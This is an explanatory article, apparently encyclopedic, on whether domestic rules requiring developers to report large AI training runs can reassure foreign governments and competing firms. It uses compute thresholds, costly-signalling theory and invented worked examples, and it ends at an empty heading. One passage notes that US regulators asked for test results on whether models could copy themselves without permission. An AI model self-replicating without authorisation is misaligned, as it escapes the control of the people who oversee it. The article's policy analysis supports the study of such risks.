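# Government reporting of large AI training runs as a signal to foreign rivals

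## What a training-run filing is and what a rival could learn from it

Government reporting of large AI training runs requires the developers of the most capable AI models to give a public authority information about what they are building. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially alters it. A filing is any report, notice or registration that provides this information, and it can cover a model, a run or the cluster of computers behind it. The United States introduced such a requirement in 2023 and has since repealed it. The EU has one in force, several US states have passed their own, and China keeps a registry of algorithms.

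Regulators keep most of what they receive confidential, but outsiders can still see the rules. A rival, meaning a foreign government or a competing firm, decides how fast to move partly by what it believes about others, and it has less reason to hurry if it expects the other side to hold back. People disagree about whether a domestic reporting rule can encourage that belief abroad. Some think the rule itself can reassure rivals. Others think filings that nobody abroad can read will change nothing, and still others think filings matter mainly as groundwork for checks that outsiders might one day carry out.

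### Training compute and the thresholds

The US and EU rules single out large runs by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

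Two facts about a language model are enough for a rough estimate. Let P be the number of parameters, the adjustable numerical values inside the model, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Then training compute C is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six in the formula comes from about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) offer developers this formula for large models of the standard "dense" design, which use every parameter to process every token.

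Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The guidelines also allow a hardware-based count, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they actually reach. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes the chip achieves half of that. At that rate, the invented run would occupy 25,000 chips for about 90 days.

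A threshold is the amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a systemic-risk model, its class for the most capable general-purpose models. The 2023 US rules used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The table compares the invented run with both thresholds and with two real models, using estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models.

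| Threshold or training run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| EU threshold | 1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), Epoch AI estimate | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Invented model | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| US threshold | 1 × 10^26 |
| Grok-3 (xAI), Epoch AI estimate | 4.6 × 10^26 |

So the hypothetical run would trigger a filing in Brussels, provided the developer meant to sell the model in Europe, but would have fallen four per cent short of the threshold for one in Washington. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer would cross the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in only about a year and a half.

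Regulators chose compute over other measures mostly for convenience. Heim and Koessler point out that compute tends to rise with capability, is easy to measure and is hard to cut without making the model worse. It also tracks budgets, so a threshold can spare small firms (they estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million in computing). Two of their other reasons matter more to foreign rivals. A developer can estimate compute and report it to a regulator before the run begins, and an outside party such as a data-centre operator can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that uses a lot of power, which makes compute detectable in a way that data and algorithms are not.

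The compute figure is a poor guide to danger, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Compute correlates loosely with a model's error rate, error rate with capability, and capability with risk. Improvements after the main training run can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more compute would. The two conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely. A rival that somehow saw the figure "9.6 × 10^25" could estimate fairly well what the developer spent, but only roughly what the model can do.

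### From the developer to the regulator

Developers reserve chips for a large run well ahead, so they know roughly how big it will be. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the run's training compute before the main run starts, and a developer whose estimate passes the threshold has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%, so the true figure for the invented model could be anywhere between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The notice therefore would not show whether the run had crossed the US threshold.

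The American version involved more exchanges between companies and the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that companies report each quarter whether they had a training run above 10^26 operations under way or planned for the next six months. If a company did, the bureau would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions included how the company protected the model's weights (the files that hold its parameters) and what tests for dangerous abilities had found. The bureau had already collected such information once, through a compulsory survey it issued in January 2024.

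Regulators can also learn about a training run from the cloud companies that rent out the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue for this in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) because developers have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves. Cloud companies already hold billing records and basic technical data, from which they could probably tell that a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. The 2023 US order called for them to report only on foreign customers. When a developer owns its data centres, or has an exclusive partnership with the company that does, the data centre owner's report is hardly independent of the developer's.

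The compute figure is also incomplete. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but need not count exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, or the training of a larger model whose outputs then teach a smaller one. These omissions may be large. The Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes AI companies using a lot of their total compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before a big run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. Two regulators with different counting rules could therefore receive different figures for the same model.

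### What comes out at the far end

Four things may reach a rival: the fact that the rule exists, whatever the regulator publishes, whatever leaks, and the filing itself.

Anyone can read the rule, including its threshold, deadlines and penalties. Most rivals usually have no other evidence, and the rule reveals more about the government that adopted it than about any model.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A rival could learn from the list that a particular model passed the test for systemic risk, though the article does not require the list to show by how much. The US proposal did not include a public list, and the bureau promised to treat everything it received as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that gave it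 the power to request the information.

In two cases from 2026, outsiders learned which AI companies were talking to the European Commission and roughly about what, but did not get the documents. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it did not publicly identify the companies that received the questions on safety. By October a Swiss wire story, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, had named two of the companies in its headline. Earlier that summer, Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, relaying Reuters, quoted an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their security incidents before the public knew. Neither case concerned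 a notice about a training run, and it is not clear that either was a leak in the strict sense.

A foreign rival almost never sees a filing. The bureau called the information it was asking for "extremely sensitive", and Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of strategic and commercial secrets among the main risks of governing AI through compute. An intelligence service might steal one filing, but it would not know how many others existed.

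### Reassurance as a change of belief

A rival watching another government wants to know whether that government is restrained, meaning it would hold back if others did, or racing, meaning it intends to press ahead whatever it says. The rival is reassured when its belief that the other government is restrained rises enough to affect what the rival does. Probability theory provides a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change that belief.

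All the numbers in what follows are invented. Suppose a rival starts out giving 30% to "restrained" and 70% to "racing". It thinks restrained governments adopt a reporting rule 80% of the time and racing ones 50% of the time, perhaps because a racing government also likes to know what its industry is doing. Then the other government adopts a rule. The chance that a government is restrained and adopts is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The chance that it is racing and adopts is 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. Among the cases in which a rival sees a rule, the restrained share is

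0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35) ≈ 0.41

and belief rises from 30% to about 41%. Had the government adopted no rule, the same arithmetic would have taken belief down to about 15%.

Adopting the rule changes the rival's estimate only because the two types adopt it at different rates, 80% and 50%. If both adopted it at the same rate, the estimate would stay at 30%. Mimicry, in which a racing government adopts the rule to look restrained, narrows the gap. The more common rivals think mimicry is, the less adoption changes their estimate, even if mimicry is rare. A costly signal keeps the two rates apart because the wrong type would lose too much by copying it.

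Whether 41% is reassuring depends on whether it would change what the rival does. If the rival would slow its own programme only at 50% or above, the rule has changed the rival's estimate but not its behaviour. To reach 50% from the same starting point, with restrained governments still adopting the rule 80% of the time, the rival would have to believe that racing governments adopt it only about 34% of the time. A more suspicious rival, starting at 10%, would end at about 15% with the original adoption rates.

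The same calculation applies to a published list or a leaked document. The rival has to compare how often a restrained government would produce such evidence with how often a racing one would.

### Governments and firms as audiences

A foreign government mostly wants to know about the government that adopted the reporting rule, and it can learn something about what kind of government that is because adopting the rule was a choice. A competing firm is mostly interested in the developer that files, which does so because the law requires it. Cautious and reckless developers submit the same form, so a competitor can learn little from the fact that a developer filed about which kind it is.

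Firms have one advantage when they answer to the same regulator as their rivals. The EU's duties apply to any developer that sells there, wherever its headquarters are. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, notes that Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests in August. A developer in that position knows from its own dealings what the regulator asks, how closely it reads the answers and whether it follows up. It can reasonably assume that its competitors get similar treatment, though it never sees their replies. A firm under a different regulator has only the text of the law to go on. A foreign government may be better placed than that firm, since it could ask any of its own companies that file abroad about their experience.

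### Knowing of a run and knowing of restraint

A filing records that a run is taking place or soon will. The duty to report does not require restraint, which would mean deciding to make the run smaller, start it later or drop it. The developer of the invented model sends its notice to Brussels and can go ahead with training. The notice brings further duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks, but no limit on size.

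The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the US proposal partly as a way to support AI development, not to slow it. The bureau wrote that the filings would help the government decide whether it needed to "stimulate development" of such models, and its press release referred to "furthering America's technological leadership". The proposal also addressed safety and misuse by hostile states, but a foreign official reading it would still have seen that the US government was assessing an industry it wanted to be strong.

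Rivals already know about many runs without any filing. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and 22 others that it could not rule out. When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch estimates compute from test scores, and in its own checks it found that this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the invented run, an error of that size gives a range from about 4.4 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider could be fairly confident that the model was past the EU threshold but could not tell whether it was past the American one. A rival who saw the filing would have a narrower range and might learn of the run some months earlier.

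That is useful intelligence, but it does little to reassure a rival, because companies train large models under both restrained and racing governments. A figure higher than the rival expected could even alarm it. A series of filings would be better evidence of restraint if the largest runs stayed the same size for two or three years while the country's stock of chips kept growing. The rival would need to see those filings and have some reason to believe that no large run was missing.

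## The case that domestic reporting rules can reassure rivals

Some people argue that a domestic reporting rule can reassure rivals who never read the filings, because a government gives something up, or puts something at risk, by adopting the rule and keeping it. Their argument draws on research about how states make threats and promises believable.

Reporting rules could also help even if they reassure a rival only slightly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think complete reassurance would be very hard. But if an adversary already doubts that AI could give anyone such power, or that the US is on course to get it, a little more confidence in US restraint might be enough to stop it from attacking first. Deciding whether to speed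 up an AI programme is a much less drastic choice than going to war, and a small increase in confidence could persuade a rival that is already close to slowing down. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects militaries and companies to cut more corners on safety if nobody finds credible signals of this kind, because they will fear losing to foreign competitors.

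### Four kinds of costly signal

The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A state ties its hands when it does something, such as making a public promise, that will cost it only if it later breaks its word. It sinks costs when it immediately spends something it cannot recover, whatever it does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it. Combining these two distinctions gives four possibilities, so Quek added installment costs and reducible costs.

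Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
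| Sunk costs | At once | No | Registration requirements for algorithms |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Accounting tools for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

A duty to report training runs resembles the registration requirements that the three authors list under sunk costs, but it also has features of other kinds of signal. The government sinks some costs when it drafts the rule and hires people to read the filings. Developers then file every quarter or for every new model, which is an installment cost. The government may also suffer politically if it later drops the rule or ignores breaches, so its hands are partly tied. Quek thinks most real signals are mixtures like this. For example, when the US builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will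 defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost.

Reducible costs are the hardest to find in a reporting rule. Quek's examples are mostly preparations for war, such as bomb shelters, which a state pays for in advance and which reduce its losses if it has to fight. Patell and Guest apply the idea to reassurance by suggesting that a state could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it honours its commitment to restraint, but reporting rules involve no such deposit.

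### Which costs people believe

Quek tested the four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then saw one kind of signal, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

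| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low price, only reducible costs made the threat more believable than a free one. The table shows slight falls in believability for sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, but these could be due to chance. At the high price, sunk costs and tied hands both helped. Installment costs still did not clearly help, perhaps because people discount costs the sender has yet to pay.

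Comparisons across a row of the table are more reliable than comparisons down a column. Zero-cost signals are equivalent whatever their label, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have affected the ratings. The subjects were also members of the public judging a threat of war between fictional countries, and a ministry judging another government's AI policy may reason differently.

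Filing a report costs almost nothing compared with the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the computing in a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Quek's results suggest that observers will ignore a filing if it is a low sunk cost or a low installment cost. Anyone who thinks reporting rules can reassure rivals therefore has to argue either that the rules burden a government racing to develop AI more than they appear to, or that they can reassure without being burdensome.

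### The burden on a state's own firms

Filling out the form is the least burdensome part of complying with a reporting rule. Under the 2024 US proposal, engineers would also have had to stop other work to answer the government's follow-up questions, and officials would have had grounds to ask for more. A government that wants its developers to go as fast as possible should mind this burden more than one that is willing to wait.

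Suppose, with invented numbers, that being thought restrained is worth 3 units to any government. A restrained government loses 1 unit by adopting a reporting rule, while a racing government loses 5 because it puts a higher value on each week of delay to its developers. Adopting the rule would leave the restrained government 2 units ahead and the racing one 2 behind, so only the restrained one adopts it. A rival that knew these figures could infer from the rule's adoption that the government was restrained, without seeing any filings.

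The result depends on the 5 being larger than the 3. A racing government might gain far more than 3 from fooling its rivals, which is why Patell and Guest reject sunk and installment costs as proof of restraint. But they consider an extreme case in which the deceiver ends up with overwhelming power over everyone else. A government that expects to gain only a few months' lead by deception has less reason to attempt it.

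Another difficulty is that developers bear most of the burden of a reporting rule, while the rival wants to know about the government. CSET's paper warns that companies may see costs differently from governments, and that their interests may conflict with their home country's. The burden is evidence about the government only if the government cares about its developers' complaints and adopts the rule anyway. Foreign observers could look at the lobbying, because a rule that the country's largest AI companies fought in public is better evidence than one they welcomed. An autocracy can burden its companies as well as a democracy can, so this way of reassuring rivals does not depend on a free press or independent courts, though outsiders need some way to tell that the companies comply.

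### The price of breaking a public law

Leaders who go back on a public commitment may lose support at home, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. A rival that expects a government to lose support for abandoning a reporting rule has some reason to think the rule will last.

Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Makito Takei as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, and told some of them that this broke an earlier commitment to peace. Those who were told about the broken commitment trusted the country's future promises less. The drop was larger for China, an American rival (0.40 on a four-point scale), than for Japan, an American ally (0.16). The experiment did not test whether the prospect of losing trust makes an assurance more believable,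 and it did not measure blame by the country's own citizens.

In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026), 1,404 American subjects read about a foreign leader who either threatened a US military base and then backed down, or made no threat. The subjects then guessed whether the leader's own people would approve. The share expecting approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points when the leader headed a democracy and 30.0 when the leader was a dictator, a difference too small to be meaningful. So people in a target country expect foreign leaders, including dictators, to lose approval at home for backing down.

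Everyone can see a government back down from a threat, but it can stop enforcing a reporting rule without telling anyone. Someone then has to expose the lapse, usually a journalist, a legislator or an insider if the filings are confidential. In practice, holding the government to the rule through public blame requires a press free enough to report the lapse, even if foreigners expect blame under any regime. Elections would add to the political penalty, though the survey gives no sign that rivals take them into account.

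A domestic law has one advantage over a promise to another country, which is that voters may be more willing to punish a leader for abandoning it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the US gained from it. A reporting rule is a commitment to the country's own citizens, who may want it for their own safety and resent losing it. But it commits the government only to collecting reports, so a rival can count on the threat of punishment by voters to protect little more than the flow of information to the regulator.

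### Exposure of false filings

A rival that never reads a filing might still trust it somewhat if other people could expose a false filing. Engineers know how large a training run was, the data centre's owner knows how many chips it supplied, and accountants see the bills.

Suppose that 20 people know a filing is false, and that each has a 3% chance of speaking out in any one year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within the year is

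1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

Over three years, the chance that someone exposes a false filing rises to about 84%. In a country where people are afraid to speak out, each person's chance of exposing it might be 0.1% a year, and the three-year figure would be only about 6%. A rival that initially gave the filing a 50% chance of being false could lower that to about 14% after three years without a disclosure in the first country, but only to about 48% in the second.

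This route depends more than any other on free institutions. Journalists must be able to publish what an insider tells them, and courts must be willing to protect the insider and punish the developer, even one the government favours. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which California's 2025 law includes, makes each person more likely to speak out.

Courts are most useful when a developer has deceived its own government, because the government also wants the truth. If officials are hiding a state project, they can invoke national security against courts and journalists, and the rival would have to rely on a leak to learn about it.

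### What silence could mean

Under a standing duty to report, a developer that files nothing in effect states that it has nothing to report. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason to think that acts that take little effort, and even silence, can convey a message, provided that a state fixes their meaning in advance.

In their model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. A defender with high resolve would fight for it, and one with low resolve would give it up. The challenger cannot tell which type it faces, but before deciding whether to attack, it sees whether the defender takes some costly action, such as a military exercise.

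Without any prior commitment, the resolute defender has to give up enough to make bluffing unprofitable. A bluffer would keep a prize worth ω if the bluff worked, and it would work with probability F, the share of challengers who back off when certain the defender will fight. The resolute defender therefore has to give up at least F × ω to send the signal. With F = 0.4 and ω = 0.8, values from one of the paper's examples, the minimum is 0.32.

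Suppose that before the defender knows how resolute it will be, it passes a law fixing which action it will take in each case. It can no longer bluff, so the signal does not have to involve a large sacrifice. Any action visibly different from doing nothing is enough, even the one that requires the smallest sacrifice, 0.1 in the same example.

The law can even assign the costly action to the defender with low resolve, so that doing nothing signals high resolve. Sawada and colleagues call this a "reversal of meaning". It lowers the average cost when high resolve is more likely than low resolve. If the action costs 0.1 and the chance of high resolve is 80%, the average cost is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 when the high-resolve defender must act, but only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 when the low-resolve defender must.

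A reporting duty looks much like the reversed arrangement. Developers with large runs bear the small burden of filing, and those without file nothing. If the paper's result applied here, rivals could take a year with few or no filings as a sign of restraint, even though filing is easy. But the paper deals only with deterrence, and applying its result to reassurance faces several obstacles.

The most serious difficulty is that the challenger in the model sees what the defender does, whereas a foreign government cannot see confidential filings and so cannot tell when there are none. The regulator would have to publish something, even if only the number of filings it received each quarter. There would also have to be periods without filings. If the leading developers cross the threshold every few months, only a much higher threshold would produce a year without any.

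The law also has to bind the government. Sawada and colleagues assume that agencies carry out the law as written, which they think is plausible where the rule of law is strong. They leave for future research the case where a government can change or bend its plan. This route therefore requires courts that can make the executive follow its own rules. A free press isn't strictly necessary if the regulator's published count is reliable, but in practice the press would help keep it reliable.

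A government may not want rivals to know whether it is restrained. The paper assumes that the defender does better on average when challengers learn its type than when they have to guess, but this may not hold for reassurance. Suppose a rival slows down only if it puts the chance that the government is restrained at 50% or more, and the government wants it to slow down in either case. If the rival starts at 30%, it never slows down when left to guess, but with full information it slows down in the 30% of cases where the government is restrained. If it starts at 60%, it slows down without being told, so full information could only make things worse for the government. A government therefore has reason to bind itself to disclosure only if rivals distrust it.

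In the model, the defender's action reveals what it intends to do, but even a perfect record of no filings would show only that no large run took place. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that a law fixing in advance who must file can make a public notice believable even if filing it takes little effort. Reporting rules therefore need not be burdensome to be informative.

### Firms under one regulator

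Unlike states, competing firms answer to a common authority. A developer may fear that a competitor is hiding a training run or skipping the tests that come with reporting one, but it does not need to see the competitor's filing if it trusts the regulator to catch and punish cheating.

If hiding a run would save a developer $20 million and the fine is $100 million, hiding it saves money on average only when the chance of being caught is below 20%. A developer cannot observe its competitor's chance of being caught, but it can estimate that chance from its own dealings with the regulator. It can also assume that the competitor has reached the same conclusion about the developer, so neither has to hide a run for fear that the other will.

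Reporting rules can reassure rivals only to the extent that the regulator does its job well. A foreign developer may suspect that officials treat a leading domestic company leniently. Independent courts help because a company can challenge a penalty that others have escaped. A free press matters less, since each company has direct knowledge of the regulator. The regulator's reach matters a good deal because a competitor that sells a model only outside Europe has no duty to report it to Brussels.

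The reassurance also covers only what the law requires. A developer can be fairly sure that a competitor reports its large runs and carries out the duties that follow, which removes one reason to cut corners. But the developer does not learn whether the competitor plans to train a model ten times larger next year.

### The US order and a possible Chinese law

Owen Daniels, who co-wrote the 2023 report, discussed the US executive order as a signal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarises the article as emphasising the importance of clear signals in AI policy. According to its subtitle, governments that highlight their intent can avoid dangerous miscalculations about AI. By that standard, the reporting rule that the Commerce Department later proposed under the order was a confusing signal, since officials presented it partly as a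 way to further American leadership.

An advocate of stricter AI rules in China has made a similar argument about Beijing. China's premier, Li Qiang, has called for international cooperation on AI safety. The advocate doubts that American leaders will take such calls seriously while China's leading AI companies publish no safety policies, as was the case in late 2025. The advocate argues that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's would make the calls more credible and might help bring the United States back to negotiations. The advocate wants the law mainly to make a catastrophe less likely, and treats the signal as a further benefit.

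Chinese regulators could enforce such a law. They already make companies filter training data and test models extensively before release to prevent politically forbidden answers. But if Chinese companies are used to heavier rules than this one, Beijing would give up little by adopting it, and American officials could infer less from its doing so. Those officials would also have few independent courts or newspapers in China to rely on to expose a false report.

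The proposal is more likely to reassure rivals than a confidential reporting rule would be, because it is based on a law that makes companies publish their safety policies. Foreigners could read what the companies had committed to. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also release their models for anyone to download, so American researchers could repeat the published safety tests on those models.

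## The case that filings a rival never sees cannot reassure it

Researchers abroad can test a model they have downloaded, but they cannot check a filing that a regulator keeps confidential. They can see only the rule that requires it, and sceptics doubt that this is enough to reassure a rival, because a government racing to build powerful AI can pass the same rule as a restrained one. The officials who read the filings have interests of their own and may be out of office by the time the most powerful models arrive. The rule could also make rivals more nervous.

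### When mimicry pays

Let p be the chance that adopting a reporting rule makes a rival slow down, B the gain to a racing government if the rival does, and c the cost of filing. On average, a racing government gains from mimicry whenever

p × B > c

With the invented values p = 0.3, B = 100 and c = 1, mimicry gains the government 30 on average, or 29 after subtracting c. Mimicry would still leave the government better off if the chance of slowing the rival were only 2%.

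A reporting rule could even benefit a government that is racing to develop advanced AI. In its proposed rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said it needed to know how many companies were developing advanced models or had the hardware to do so (Federal Register, 2024). A racing government that wants the same information might adopt a reporting rule even if no one abroad noticed.

Rivals can work this out, which lowers p. But if they ignored the rule completely, racing governments would stop adopting it for show, and the rule would become informative again. In theory the two sides settle where p equals c/B, which is 1% in this example. With the earlier rival, which slows down only at 50%, racing governments would adopt the rule just often enough to keep the rival undecided. The rival would slow down only once in every hundred times it saw the rule.

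The risk of exposure makes mimicry less attractive. If d is the chance that someone exposes the government and L is what it then loses, mimicry pays only when

p × B > c + d × L

With the original numbers, mimicry is no longer worthwhile once d × L exceeds 29. In the earlier example, a false filing had a 6% chance of being exposed within three years in a country where insiders are afraid to speak out, and an 84% chance in one where they are not. The table shows how large the loss would have to be in each case.

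| Chance of exposure (d) | Loss needed to stop mimicry (L) |
|---|---|
| 6% | about 480 |
| 10% | 290 |
| 50% | 58 |
| 84% | about 35 |

The loss has to be almost five times the prize in the repressive country, but only about a third of the prize in the open one. If exposure also stopped the rival from slowing down, the government would lose the prize as well, but at a 10% chance of exposure this lowers the required loss only from 290 to 260.

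Free institutions can make it risky for a racing government to pose as a restrained one, provided there is something to expose. A government that exempts a secret project from its own reporting rule risks exposure. But a racing government can collect accurate filings on larger and larger runs without hiding any of them or breaking its word. To expose it, an insider would have to reveal what its leaders intend, which fewer people know and which is much harder to prove.

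### Officials with a stake in the results

Even if every developer files honestly, the filings go to a government that cares who wins. That government could learn something alarming about a domestic company and keep quiet, or find that a company had fallen behind and help it catch up.

The bureau was open about its military interest in the filings. It planned to collect them under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry able to supply the military. In the Federal Register, it described how manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment, and concluded that the government had to be ready to act so that defence manufacturers could get the most capable American models.

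An executive order of June 2026 gives US intelligence officials an even larger role. Under it, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. This access is voluntary, unlike a filing, but it shows which officials would examine the models. According to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the director of the National Security Agency controls the classified designation that determines which models qualify. The agency spies on foreign communications, and the designation is for models that are especially good at hacking. A foreign government could reasonably suspect that the agency wants to use such models as well as guard against them.

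Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order also lets officials help developers choose which trusted partners also get access, but sets no criteria for the choice. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the Defense Department had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. The government buys from AI companies and can shut them out of defence work, so it is hardly a neutral reader of their reports.

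An announcement from such a government would do little to reassure a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government with nothing to hide would always announce that the filings contained nothing worrying, and that one with something to hide would announce the same thing 90% of the time. A rival that gave a 30% chance to "nothing to hide" before the announcement would afterwards give

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 32%

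The rival may not see the developer and the government as separate. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival who thinks this way would see a company's report to its government as one part of the state reporting to another.

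But a government with its own interests at stake can still review filings carefully. The bureau also asked for test results on whether models could help terrorists make biological weapons or could copy themselves without permission. It wanted reliable models partly because a failure in military use could injure or kill people. A rival can count on the US government to take these dangers seriously because they threaten the United States too. That trust extends to accidents and theft, but not to what the government might deliberately do with a working model.

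Another remedy is to show the secrets to more people. The US Defense Department runs its most sensitive weapons work in special access programs. The secretary of defense can waive the normal reporting on some of these, so that only a few senior members of Congress and their staff hear about them. Patell and Guest suggest ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI. A reporting rule could similarly require filings to go to legislators as well as to a ministry. That would make it harder for officials to hide bad news, though legislators may want their country to win the race as much as officials do.

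### Restraint that may not last

Even if a rival somehow became certain that another government was restrained, it would still have to worry about what that government might do later. Patell and Guest study the hardest case, in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every sphere and to keep that power indefinitely. They identify two problems with signals sent before the United States gains this advantage.

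The power shift problem is that a government's conduct today may reveal little about how it would behave with far more power. Penalties that restrain it now might no longer matter if, for example, AI made the country so much richer that it could easily pay them. The type shift problem is that the government may change, either because voters replace its leaders or because the same leaders become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance.

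The model shows why sunk costs do not reassure a rival. State A is either restrained or aggressive and can pay to send a signal. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A acquires the advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

Suppose a war would leave each side 20 worse off, and an aggressive A would gain 100 by using its advantage, while a restrained A would gain nothing. If the signal prevents an attack, it is worth up to 20 to a restrained A, which avoids the war, and up to 120 to an aggressive A, which avoids the war and then gains 100. Any burden heavy enough to deter an aggressive A from signaling would therefore also deter a restrained A, which would give up at a much lower level. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which looking restrained was worth the same to both types and the rule burdened the racing government more.

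Installment costs fail for the same reason. Tied hands can work in the model, but only if the penalty for breaking the commitment is at least 100, the gain from breaking it. The political penalty for dropping a reporting rule would be far smaller.

The type shift problem also has a simple formula. Let q be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gets the advantage, w the cost of war to the rival, and V the rival's loss if the government uses the advantage against it. A rival that is sure the government is restrained today will hold off only if

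q ≤ w / V

If w is 20 and V is 100, the rival can tolerate a 20% chance of a change. Suppose each election has a 15% chance of bringing in an aggressive government that then stays in power. The rival would hold off if it expected one election before the advantage arrived, but not if it expected two, because two elections would raise the chance to 1 − 0.85², or about 28%.

The reply from Patell and Guest, mentioned earlier, is that a rival with doubts needs less reassurance. Suppose a rival puts the chance that AI can give any country such an advantage at 70%. If it can, the rival puts the chance that the US is on course to get it at 60%, and if so, the chance that the US would use it to threaten other countries' survival at 50%. The chance of disaster is then

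0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 21%

This is just above the 20% at which the rival would attack. If reassurance lowered the last probability from 50% to 45%, the total would fall to about 19% and the rival would not attack. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs US restraint to last only until then. Regular diplomacy can renew the reassurance, which helps if the rival fears that the US will change its mind. A confidential filing cannot do this, although a government that keeps its reporting rule after an election provides some evidence of continuity.

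The reply is weaker when the rival is deciding whether to speed up its AI programme, because racing usually does the rival much less harm than war. If speeding up meant a loss of 5 units but prevented a disaster that would mean a loss of 100, the rival would race whenever it put the chance of disaster above 5%. Lowering its estimate from 21% to 19% would not change its decision. The reporting rule could change the decision only for a rival whose doubts had already lowered its estimate to close to 5%.

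### Rules that make a rival more nervous

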